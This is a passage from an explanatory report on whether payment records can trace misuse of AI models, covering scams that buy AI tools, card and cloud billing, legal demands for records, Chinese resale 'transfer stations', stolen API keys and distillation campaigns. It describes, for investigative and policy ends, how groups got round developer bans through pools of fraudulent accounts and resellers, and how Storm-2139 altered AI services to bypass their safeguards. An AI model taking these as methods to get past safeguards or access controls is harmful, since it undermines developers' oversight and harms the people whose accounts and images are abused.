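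Neither idea follows from the comparison alone, since large scams may be more likely to buy AI. Price probably doesn't stop the small ones. A year of Haotian with one custom face costs $2,496, about what the median scam with no visible AI purchase takes in over five days. But a large operation has staff to learn the software and enough video calls to make it worthwhile.

Large scams are also easier to link to a vendor. Suppose every scam bought the same AI tool and the tool didn't help. Chainalysis would know many addresses for a scam with thousands of victims, and perhaps one for a scam with ten, so it would find the large scam's purchase more often. The table would still show scams linked to AI vendors taking more money.

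Burns Koven's other figures support this explanation. By a similar comparison, scams that use phishing kits (ready-made fake websites and messages) are 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams, and those that buy social media accounts in bulk are 238 times more effective. A kit is unlikely to turn a scam that makes $1,000 into one that makes $688,000. It is much more likely that industrial operations buy all these things with cryptocurrency and small ones buy few of them.

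An opposite error would make any real effect of AI look smaller than it is, because the group with no visible payment includes some AI users. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scams buy AI through ordinary payment channels, and others can use free software. Haotian itself appears to rely largely on open-source face-swapping tools.

Chainalysis could better test whether AI makes scams bigger by using data it already has. The blockchain records when a scam first paid an AI vendor and when its victims paid, so an analyst could compare the scam's takings before and after that first purchase, and do the same for scams that were the same size at the time but didn't buy from an AI vendor. The 4.5-fold difference is good evidence that scams with visible AI purchases are bigger, but until someone makes this comparison, it is weak evidence that AI is the reason.

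### Individual buyers

The buyers in that comparison are visible mainly because they run scams that take cryptocurrency from victims. Someone who buys a tool once and receives no money on a blockchain is much harder to spot. United Nations experts believed that North Korean IT workers were using OnlyFake documents to get jobs under false names, and they wrote to Nazarenko in February 2024 asking for information. According to Antipov, he refused.

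In November 2026, a Florida man was sentenced to 47 months in prison for impersonating a popular streamer, partly with an AI copy of his voice, and defrauding investors of about $260,000 in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026). The cryptocurrency was the victims' money, not the man's payment for a voice-cloning tool.

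None of these cases involved ledger tracing that identified a buyer of ordinary model access, such as prepaid credit from OpenAI or Anthropic, and led to a prosecution or a ban. Such cases may have gone unreported, because a developer can close an account without disclosing how it found the customer.

Sellers seem easier to trace than individual buyers. A seller has to tell customers where to send money, so a journalist or an FBI agent can get an address by placing an order. Chainalysis was able to use one address to connect Haotian to more than two years of revenue. A seller with regular income also has to move it, and each withdrawal is another chance that they will use an account in their own name, as Nazarenko did. A buyer may pay once from a new wallet and never use it again.

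There are too few cases to show how large this advantage is. Police and journalists have good reason to pursue sellers first, since one seller may supply hundreds of criminals, and this alone would produce more cases against sellers. Some buyers would also be easy to name if anyone looked. If a customer paid Haotian directly from an exchange account, the exchange has a record of the withdrawal and, if its identity checks worked, the customer's real name.

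Investigators who went through such a list would still have to find out why each person had paid, since the news site 404 Media has bought from Haotian and the FBI has bought from OnlyFake.

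## Who holds the records when AI access is paid for by card or invoice?

Someone who buys model access with a card leaves records at several private companies. Of these, a bank is usually best able to identify the buyer, but it cannot see what the buyer did with the model.

### $500 of API credit, paid by card

Suppose Alice uses her credit card to buy $500 of API credit from an AI developer.

1. She types her card details into a payment page. On many sites a payment processor such as Stripe runs that part of the page, so the full card number goes to the processor, and the developer receives only a reference and the last four digits.
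2. The processor asks for approval through a card network, such as Visa.
3. The network forwards the request to the issuing bank, which gave Alice her card. The bank checks her credit limit, looks for signs of fraud and replies within seconds.
4. The developer adds $500 to her account. The money arrives later, minus fees, usually in one deposit with many other customers' payments.

| Company | What it records | What it cannot see |
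|---|---|---|
| Issuing bank | Alice's verified name and address, the seller, the amount, the date, and her other purchases with the card | Her API account and her requests to the model |
| Card network | The card number, the seller, the amount and the time, for cards from many banks | Her requests, and usually her name |
| Payment processor | The card number, the billing details she typed, and often her email and IP address | Her requests, and purchases from sellers that use other processors |
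| AI developer | Her account name and email, the last four digits of the card, each purchase of credit, and the use of her API key | The full card number, and what she buys elsewhere, including from rival developers |

Only the developer can link the payment to the requests, but Alice's bank has better proof of who she is. An investigator who wants to show that a named person misused a model therefore needs records from both companies, and can match them by date, amount and the last four digits of the card.

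Prepayment can also come months before the misuse. If Alice buys credit in March and uses it for an attack in June, her June bank statement won't show the purchase.

### Cloud marketplaces and bank transfers

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell other developers' models through their cloud services. If Alice spends her $500 there, the cloud company usually adds it to her monthly bill. If she also owes $220 for storage and a website, her bank will record a single $720 payment to the cloud company, with nothing to show that any of it was for AI.

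The cloud company's itemised bill shows which model Alice used and how much. The developer receives its share of many customers' spending. When the cloud company runs the model on its own machines, the developer may never learn her name or see her requests. If an investigator asks only the developer, it could truthfully answer that it has no such customer.

A company that rents chips under a contract normally receives an invoice and pays by bank transfer. If it pays $500,000 for one month at $2.74 per H100-hour, it gets about 182,000 hours, enough to run about 250 chips continuously. The buyer's bank and the seller's bank each record the two companies' names, their account numbers, the amount and perhaps an invoice number. Neither bank can tell whether the invoice covers 250 chips or ordinary file storage.

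The compute provider holds records of usage, because it has to measure what each customer uses in order to bill for it. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the US Department of Commerce, Heim and Egan (2023) argue that governments could use these measurements without asking providers to collect more about their customers. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) add that providers could probably distinguish training a model from using one to answer requests, mostly with information they already have. However, providers could not confirm what data a customer trained on without access to the customer's code and data.

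A customer can also split a large job among several providers, as Heim and Egan warn, and each provider sees only its own part. The customer's bank may see payments to all of them, but it doesn't know how much computing each payment bought.

### Does AI have fewer intermediaries?

The number of companies that keep a record of a typical AI purchase gives little support to the argument that AI payments should be easy to trace because they pass through fewer hands than cryptocurrency does.

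| Route | Companies with a record | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Card, direct from the developer | Issuing bank, card network, processor, developer | 4 |
| Card, through a cloud marketplace | Issuing bank, card network, processor, cloud company, developer | 5 |
| Bank transfer for compute | Buyer's bank, seller's bank, compute provider | 3 |
| x402, with USDC from an exchange | Buyer's bank, exchange, facilitator, seller | 4 |

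These counts are minimums, because card payments often involve a further bank on the seller's side and an international transfer may pass through several banks. Alice's direct card purchase involves as many record holders as a stablecoin purchase, and the marketplace route involves one more. Bank transfers involve the fewest, but they are mainly for large contracts between companies that already know each other's names.

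Nine companies took about 78% of the $168 billion that businesses worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives the market shares calculated by the analyst firm Synergy Research Group. AWS had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Oracle and Alibaba each had 4%, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) had 3%, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce had 2% each.

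The three largest cloud providers had a combined market share of 61%. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put it at 63% a year earlier, so newer companies have gained a little market share. The figures also include databases, storage and other ordinary cloud services, so they are only a rough guide to who sells AI.

An investigator who questioned only the three largest companies would cover most of this spending but could still miss the customer they were looking for. The other 39% comes to about $65 billion in one quarter. Running 10,000 H100s for 90 days would cost $59 million, as calculated earlier, which is less than 0.1% of that. Some of the other sellers, such as Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, are Chinese, and an American or European investigator may have little chance of getting their records.

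### The same $500 on a public ledger

Suppose Alice instead buys 500 USDC at an exchange, withdraws it to her own wallet and pays a seller of model access from there.

| | Card payment | USDC on a public ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a search | An agency with legal powers, a party to a lawsuit, or one of the companies involved | Anyone who has an address or the details of the transfer |
| How long it takes | Typically days or weeks after a legal order, and often months across borders | Minutes to find the transfer, then a similar wait for a name |
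| What identity is available | A customer whose identity the bank has checked, and the account details at the developer | An address, and a name if the money leads back to an exchange with proper KYC checks |
| Whether an outsider can check the result | No | Yes for the transfer, no for the name |
| Whether Alice finds out | Often, because developers usually notify customers | Not from a search of the ledger |

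If the investigator already suspects Alice, the card is more useful. Her bank knows who she is and can list her payments to every AI company that charged the card directly. A new wallet would hide her purchases until someone connected it to her.

The ledger is more useful when the investigator starts from a suspicious seller. It shows every address that paid the seller's known addresses, and the investigator can search it without anyone's permission. A similar list of card customers exists only in private databases. But the investigator still needs an exchange to supply the names of the seller's crypto customers.

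### Subpoenas, warrants and bank reports

A subpoena is a legal demand for records. In the United States, a grand jury investigating a possible crime can usually issue one without first showing a judge any evidence against the customer. A search warrant requires a judge to find probable cause, which the Supreme Court (2026) describes as a "fair probability" that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

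Under OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests, an American agency needs at least a subpoena for non-content data, which includes payment information and transaction history. It needs a warrant or its equivalent for content, meaning what a user typed or uploaded and the model's responses. An agency can therefore learn how a user paid more easily than what the user asked.

The request must also identify the account unambiguously and specify the period. A card transaction's reference number might be enough to identify the account. An agency that knows only that somebody used a model to prepare an attack would struggle to identify the account.

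The number of requests is growing quickly. OpenAI received 57 non-content requests in the second half of 2024 and disclosed data for 43. In the second half of 2025, it received 224 and disclosed data for 146, covering 307 accounts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 for the first half of 2026, nearly eleven times the number 18 months earlier. Requests for content rose from 13 to 146 over the same period. These totals exclude national security demands, which US law allows companies to report only in broad ranges. They also don't show how many requests concerned misuse of AI, since a suspect's chats can be evidence of almost any crime.

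Anthropic receives far fewer requests. In the second half of 2025, it had 20 non-content requests about 55 accounts and provided data in response to seven. It encourages agencies to approach the customer first where possible. That makes sense if the customer is a company and the suspect is one of its employees, but it would alert a suspect who owns the account.

Both companies normally notify the user, although a court can forbid this. OpenAI may also disclose data without a legal order when somebody's life is in danger. It received ten such requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data for one. OpenAI (2026) also accepts subpoenas in civil cases, so an attacked business could sue the unknown attacker and try to obtain the account records that way.

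US law requires banks to send the Treasury a suspicious activity report, without waiting for a request, when a transaction looks like a possible crime. It also forbids them from telling the customer. The usual threshold has long been $5,000. A $500 payment to a well-known AI company falls below that and would look ordinary anyway. A bank is more likely to notice an unusual source of funds, such as dozens of strangers paying into an account whose holder then spends all the money on API credit.

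Requests between countries are slower. OpenAI sometimes answers a foreign agency directly, if the demand would be binding on a company in that country and answering it is consistent with US law. Otherwise the agency has to use a treaty or another official government channel. The agency can ask OpenAI to preserve the data for 90 days and then for another 90, but a treaty request may take longer than that. Without a preservation request, OpenAI may delete the records in the normal course of business, whereas a transfer recorded on a blockchain would remain.

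### Does a customer have a right to privacy in payment records?

American investigators can often obtain payment records without a warrant because of *United States v. Miller*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches did not cover a bank customer's cheques and deposit slips. He had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank, and its employees saw it in the course of their work. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. In 1978 Congress passed a law that generally requires federal agencies to notify customers before obtaining their bank records, but it largely exempts grand jury subpoenas.

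The Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Gratkowski* (2020) applied the third-party doctrine to cryptocurrency. Federal agents were investigating a website that sold images of child sexual abuse for bitcoin. They used an outside tracing service to find the cluster of addresses the website controlled, then sent Coinbase a grand jury subpoena for information on every customer who had paid any of those addresses. Richard Gratkowski was one of those customers, and the agents used the records to get a warrant for his house, where they found a hard drive containing the images.

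Gratkowski argued that the agents needed a warrant for both the tracing and the Coinbase records. The Fifth Circuit disagreed on both. It reasoned that Bitcoin users can hardly expect privacy in a ledger that everyone can read, and that Coinbase keeps customer records under the same law as a bank. The judges added that people who want more privacy can use Bitcoin without an exchange, if they have the technical skill.

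If the tracing service had included one wrong address, Coinbase could have handed over the records of customers who had never paid the website, before any judge had looked at the clustering.

The Supreme Court has not overruled this approach. It declined to hear a challenge from James Harper, one of more than 14,000 Coinbase customers whose records the IRS had obtained. Law360's *James Harper, Petitioner v. Michael Faulkender* (2025) reports that this left in place another appeals court's ruling against him. The Supreme Court did not decide whether that ruling was correct.

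A year later, the Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a bank robbery had made Google identify phones that were nearby at the time. The Court held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, even though Google held the data and police obtained only about two hours of it. The majority contrasted a detailed record of someone's movements with the limited information in *Miller*. It also compared the location records to emails and photographs, which people regard as their own even when a company stores them.

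Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning extends. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) treats *Miller* as good law with a shrinking reach, and notes that Justice Alito's dissent mentions Amazon purchases and a log of Venmo payments as records the Court might protect next. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) finds that the decision casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information. Wostbrock, in *Miller in a Cashless Society*, argues that describing bank records as limited relies on an outdated picture of how people pay. A modern card statement can list nearly everything a person buys, unlike a handful of cheques in the 1970s.

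A record that Alice paid an AI developer $500 on a certain date still looks much like the records in *Miller*. Her conversations with the model are closer to the emails that the Court used as an example. An itemised log of when and how heavily she used the model is harder to classify, because it could reveal her working hours and habits even though it contains nothing she wrote. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning might also help her, because it relied partly on Bitcoin not being central to most people's lives, which is much harder to argue about cards.

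Unlike *Miller*, European human rights law treats bank records as part of a person's private life even when a bank holds them, so an agency needs a legal basis and must keep its demand proportionate. A different OpenAI company also supplies users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. OpenAI requires Irish authorities to obtain an order authorised by a judge. Authorities in other countries, including the rest of the EU, generally have to send requests through official channels to Ireland.

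An EU regulation that was adopted in 2023 and applies from August 2026 is meant to speed this up. It lets authorities in one member state order an online service provider in another to produce data, normally within ten days. It does not cover financial services, so a German investigator might get Alice's account details from a developer in Ireland faster than her card records from a French bank.

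### Checking a seller's answer

Dealing with a few large sellers does help investigators. A large company has staff who handle legal requests, and it can search for every account that used the same card. It can also examine its own records without a court order and close an account the same day. An investigator who has only an x402 address often has nobody to question.

But an investigator has to trust the seller's search. If Alice has two accounts under different names and the seller finds only one, its reply will look complete. Analysts who doubt a total on a public ledger can recount it, as Ling and colleagues did with x402 payments, but nobody outside the seller could check its card sales this way.

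A seller may also want to withhold records that could help victims sue it, such as evidence that staff ignored warnings about a customer who later caused harm. The published figures can't show whether this happens. Anthropic provided data for 35% of non-content requests in the second half of 2025 and OpenAI for 65%, but the difference could come from badly drafted requests, accounts that didn't exist or a stricter policy. Anthropic received only 20 such requests, so the difference could also be chance.

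Police can test part of a seller's answer by also asking the customer's bank. If Alice's card statement shows six payments of $500 to the developer and the developer reports four, $1,000 of credit is missing from its reply. The check wouldn't catch credit that she bought with another person's card or access that she got for free. The bank also has no copy of her requests, so the check can test only the developer's payment record.

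## What happens to tracing when access is resold, pooled or stolen?

The person who pays an AI developer may not be the one who uses the model, so accurate bank and developer records can still lead an investigator to the wrong person.

Suppose Bo pays an unauthorised reseller 100 yuan through a payment app. The reseller has 300 accounts with an AI developer, opened under various names. Bo's software sends each request to the reseller's server, which forwards it through one of those accounts and passes the answer back. The payment app records Bo's payment to the reseller, and the developer has the names and cards on the 300 accounts, but neither has anything that connects Bo to the developer. If the reseller spreads Bo's 600 monthly requests evenly, each account carries two of them, mixed in with other customers' requests.

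Authorised resellers also stand between the customer and the developer, but they are known companies that investigators can subpoena. An unauthorised reseller may be an anonymous website that disappears once inquiries begin.

### China's resale market

Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (May 2026) describes how people there get it through what Chinese developers call transfer stations, which are servers outside China that forward requests as Bo's reseller does. Customers include professors, students, hobbyists and companies, and most want a better model or a lower price.

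Customers pay in yuan through Alipay or WeChat, so they don't need a foreign card. Because both apps normally verify their users' identities, a customer's real name is probably on file. But an American or European agency would need China's help to get it, and Qian finds that the Chinese government isn't especially motivated to stop developers from using American models.

The market has several layers. Suppliers provide accounts, phone numbers for signing up, and ways to pay from inside China. The transfer station runs the server and collects customers' money. Some of its customers are smaller resellers, who buy in bulk and sell to individuals on shopping sites such as Taobao. Almost nobody runs the whole chain, and most participants never deal with each other directly. An investigator who traced the card on one account might therefore find only the merchant who opened the account, who may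 not know who used it afterwards.

Transfer stations usually charge one yuan for usage that would cost a dollar from the developer, and some charge a tenth of the official rate or less. A reseller that paid full price and charged a tenth of it would lose 90 cents on every dollar of usage. Resellers must therefore get much of this access without paying full price.

Matt Lenhard investigated where it comes from in an article of July 2026, based mainly on a Chinese forum thread. Willison (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, summarises it, and skybrian, in *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, quotes it at length. Together with Qian's article, it suggests that the developer's payment records could look quite different from one account to the next:

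| Source of the reseller's access | What the developer's payment record shows |
|---|---|
| Free trial credit | No payment |
| One subscription split among several people | One payer, who may not be any of the users |
| Prepaid card | A payment, possibly without a verified name |
| Card payment that the payer later disputes | A payment that the bank has reversed |
| Stolen card | The cardholder, who is a victim |
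| Another business's API key or chatbot | That business, which pays the bill |

Only the disputed payment is likely to help much with tracing, because a payer who wants to reverse a charge on their own card has to contact the bank, which knows who they are.

Lenhard found one package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. The article reports this as about $0.13 of usage per dollar spent, which seems to invert the ratio and confuse yuan with dollars. The customer actually pays about 0.13 yuan, or roughly 2 cents, per dollar of usage. At that price, the seller either gets access almost free or doesn't deliver what it advertises.

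The ten busiest transfer stations that Lenhard tracks together receive 3.6 million website visits a month. Visits aren't the same as customers, but the traffic is clearly too high to come only from a few laboratories trying to get around a ban. One directory of these services holds a daily lottery for API keys and uses the latest Bitcoin block to prove that the draw is fair. Anyone can use the blockchain to check who won a key, but it doesn't show how the key was used afterward.

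*Free tokens for sale*, a report by the login software company Okta, says English-language sellers seem to be fewer and smaller. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes one seller, Poison Claude, which collected $100 bonus credits from AWS and sold the access they paid for. A configuration error exposed almost 900 active users. Buyers in this market pay in cryptocurrency, so investigators could make a test purchase and then trace the seller's income, as Chainalysis did with Haotian, but the ledger wouldn't show which customer made which requests.

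### Is a reseller like a mixer?

A reseller pools its customers' requests much as a mixer pools coins, which makes it hard for an outsider to match what goes in with what comes out. The similarity is limited, though, and most of the differences help the investigator.

Coins are interchangeable, but requests aren't. The developer can read what each customer asked, and people often reveal who they are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its threat report for September, describes one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, at a state-associated laboratory. The application described the laboratory's facilities and planned experiments.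 The account itself had a randomly generated email address, and its payment details would at best have led to the reseller. (Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases meant any harm.)

This advantage disappears if the developer keeps no copy of the requests. Anthropic also found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude isn't available and routed their requests through a service that retained no data. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

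The reseller may have a copy of a conversation even when the developer doesn't, because every request and answer passes through its server. A transfer station may keep a username, a payment and a complete conversation in the same database, whereas Tornado Cash has no operator with a list matching deposits to withdrawals. Chinese developers told Qian that some operators make their real profit by selling these logs as training data, although Qian couldn't verify how common this is. Police who seized such a server might learn far more from it than from any payment record.

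The need for speed also makes a reseller less private than a mixer. A mixer's customer can wait a week before withdrawing, which makes the withdrawal harder to match to the deposit by time. Someone using a model to write code expects an answer in seconds, so the reseller has to forward each request immediately. An investigator with records of a suspect's internet traffic and the model developer's usage log could compare the times of several hundred requests, and a consistent match would be hard to explain as coincidence.

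Payments are harder to follow through a reseller than through a mixer. Anyone can list the deposits and withdrawals of a mixer such as Tornado Cash, but a transfer station's customers pay through a private app. Where the station relies on free credit, it pays the developer nothing.

The customer may not have used the model they paid for. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, whose work Qian cites, tested 17 of these services and found that many substituted other models. One sold access to "Gemini-2.5" that scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 83.82% for Google's own service. A payment to a reseller for Claude is therefore weak evidence that the buyer used Claude.

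### Anthropic's distillation case

The best-documented attempt to identify users behind resellers is Anthropic's investigation of Chinese AI laboratories. It concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 700 per account. A short request to Fable 5.2 costs about 3.6 cents, so 700 would cost about $25. Even if the laboratories' requests cost ten times as much, the average account would have spent about $250, an amount unlikely to look suspicious to a bank.

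The laboratories reached Claude through commercial resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

The pattern of requests revealed the campaigns. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The prompt alone isn't suspicious, since thousands of people might write something similar. But when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, somebody is probably collecting training data.

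Anthropic then had to work out who was behind each campaign:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Payment evidence | What identified the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | None mentioned | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | None mentioned | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched its public product plans |

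Metadata here means the technical information sent with a request, not the text of the request. Anthropic also compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same people behaving the same way on their services.

Payments played a small part in this. Only the DeepSeek campaign involved shared payment methods, and it produced less than 1% of the exchanges. Together with identical usage patterns and coordinated timing, the shared payments suggested that someone was spreading work across many accounts to get more done and avoid notice. This is good evidence that the accounts were coordinated, but a reseller that paid for all of them would leave the same evidence. Anthropic used the metadata, not the payments, to connect the accounts to DeepSeek.

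Anthropic observed the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Payment records would not have shown the switch, because prepaid credit works with either model.

### How the laboratories and China responded

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reported the accusation the next day and quoted no reply from any of the three laboratories. He also reported plenty of scepticism online, much of it about Anthropic's own conduct. The company had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement has no bearing on who ran the accounts, though it may make Anthropic's complaint look hypocritical.

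*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science and technology office, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5. He linked this to Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have researched, distilled, trained and released a leading model in 15 days, which he said would be a world record. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported the exchange in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

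Xia has a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers. It is less convincing against the possibility that Moonshot added some of those answers in the last stage of training. It also doesn't address the February case, which involved earlier Claude models.

In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported researchers' objections that the US government had offered no evidence for the July claims. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claims and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

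In September three US agencies, including the FBI, publicly accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists all three laboratories from Anthropic's February post among the six. This adds some support to the February case, but outsiders still can't check it because Anthropic described its evidence without releasing the account records. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these laboratories and uses the case in the same post to argue for restricting chip exports to China. Still, MiniMax's change of direction and the metadata that led to named staff make the attribution plausible, and I would expect a company inventing a case to claim a bigger role for DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

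### Accounts that served several laboratories

By September, the resale networks were carrying much more traffic. Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. It counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone between May and July 2026, about nine times the February total for all three laboratories.

Alibaba first used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned these, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An analyst could therefore correctly conclude that one party controlled a pool but wrongly attribute all its requests to Alibaba, much like treating all the bitcoin in an exchange's cluster as the exchange's own.

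Moonshot added another layer between payer and user. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. The customers had paid Moonshot, if they had paid anyone, and didn't know they were using Claude. One was an engineer whose requests contained working passwords from several large Chinese companies. If Anthropic had banned the person whose requests came through such an account, it would have banned someone who had never tried to get access to Claude.

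Two other laboratories obtained Claude's answers in ways that a search for their payments to Anthropic would miss. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to harvest customers' conversations. If so, the customers' payments would have helped cover the cost of collecting the data.

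### When two accounts share a card

Linking accounts that share a card is the closest equivalent in AI billing to the multi-input heuristic. People seldom let strangers charge their card, so two accounts with the same card probably have the same payer, and a chain of shared cards puts several accounts in one cluster.

The developer needs more than the last four digits to tell whether accounts share a card. There are only 10,000 possible endings, so among 24,000 accounts with unrelated cards, each would share its ending with about two others by chance. To allow this check, a payment processor can give the developer a code that is the same whenever the same full card number is used.

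The payer for an account isn't always its user. Suppose an employer pays for 40 employees' accounts with one card, and one employee asks a model for help with an attack. The card identifies the employer as the payer, but not which employee made the request. If the developer banned every account on the card, it would punish 39 people who had done nothing wrong.

Virtual cards cause the opposite error. Some card companies give one customer many card numbers, often so that a stolen number can't be used elsewhere. A person who uses a new number for each account looks to the developer like many unrelated payers, just as a Bitcoin user can look like many people by using a new address for every transaction. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's first pool used virtual cards along with disposable email addresses. The card company should still know which customer received each number, so a legal order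 could reveal links between accounts that the developer can't see. But if that customer was a reseller, the order would produce the reseller's name and not Alibaba's.

Stolen cards can cause both kinds of error. If a thief uses a different stolen card for each account, the cards don't link the accounts to each other. If a card's owner already has an account with the developer, the card falsely links that account to the thief's, and the victim appears to control the thief's accounts.

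A developer can guard against these mistakes by treating a shared card as one clue among several. If two accounts share a card, send nearly identical requests and are active at the same times, they are much more likely to have a single operator than if they share only the card. Anthropic used payment methods this way in analyzing the DeepSeek campaign.

A test like Lubbertsen and colleagues' could measure how often card links are wrong. The developer would need a reseller's own list of its accounts to compare with the clusters it had found before seeing the list.

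### Stolen keys

When someone uses a stolen API key, the payment record can be accurate but misleading. The developer charges the key's owner, whose bank pays as usual, and the thief doesn't appear in the developer's or the bank's payment records. Stealing a key moves no money, so unlike a theft of bitcoin, it leaves no transfer to an address the thief controls.

Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which thieves found an exposed key and added it to a transfer station's pool within minutes. Victims' charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the misuse. Many developers bill only at the end of a period and don't cap spending by default, so a key's owner may notice nothing for weeks. Victims have little hope of recovering the money.

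Smaller losses also occur. Kirk describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 for usage he hadn't authorised, and Okta reports that an AI testing organisation lost $600,000 in credits through one stolen key. When a thief spends prepaid credit, the owner's bank statement may show nothing unusual, because the owner bought the credit legitimately.

The usage record is more helpful. It may show requests from unfamiliar IP addresses, at odd hours or for models that the owner never uses. In some of its cases, Unit 42 traced huge numbers of requests to web domains running transfer-station software. An owner who misused a model could falsely claim that the key was stolen, and investigators can use the same records to test that claim. It would be hard to believe if the suspicious requests came from the owner's usual network and continued a project that the owner had already started.

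Thieves also use stolen keys for further crimes. Anthropic investigated people suspected of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding payment not to publish it. The suspects took AI keys during several break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. An investigator who traced the payment for the AI used in the attack on the retailer would have arrived at an earlier victim.

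### Storm-2139

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes a group, which the company calls Storm-2139, that stole and resold access to AI services. According to Microsoft, its members collected customers' login details exposed in public sources and used them to enter accounts, including accounts with Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They altered the services to bypass their safeguards and sold access to others, who made sexual images of celebrities and other people without their consent.

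Some members of the group wrote the software, and others adapted it and sold it in several tiers of service and price. According to a tip sent to Microsoft's lawyers, one of the group's servers had over 3,500 users. If so, thousands of people could have been making images through the accounts of customers who knew nothing about it.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on, and the filings became public in January. Members then speculated about one another's identities in online channels that Microsoft was monitoring, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame someone else. One post claimed that a member known as "Fiz" had leaked a real name on websites where programmers share code.

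Microsoft later named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases. These are Microsoft's allegations in a civil lawsuit, not convictions.

Microsoft says its continuing investigation identified them and doesn't mention tracing payments. The bills for the stolen access would have led only to Microsoft's own customers. Users' payments to the sellers were a better lead, but an investigator could have followed them only after finding out where the sellers collected the money.

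## What can a payment say about how the AI was used?

Even when the payer is also the user, an investigator can infer something about the use from the amount alone only if that use is expensive, and most misuse of AI is cheap.

### A $190 million purchase and a 40-cent one

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that a US executive order required developers to report any training run of 10^26 operations or more, until the government rescinded the order in January 2025. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. Suppose a developer rents chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

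1. Dividing 10^26 by 4 × 10^14 gives 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of work for one chip.
2. Dividing by 3,600 gives about 69 million chip-hours. About 32,000 chips could do this in 90 days.
3. At the October rates that EconoTimes reported for an H100, the run costs $190 million (at $2.74 an hour) or $245 million (at $3.53).

Heim and colleagues give a higher estimate for the same run, 60,000 H100s for 90 days. That comes to about 130 million chip-hours, which would cost $355 million at the lower rate.

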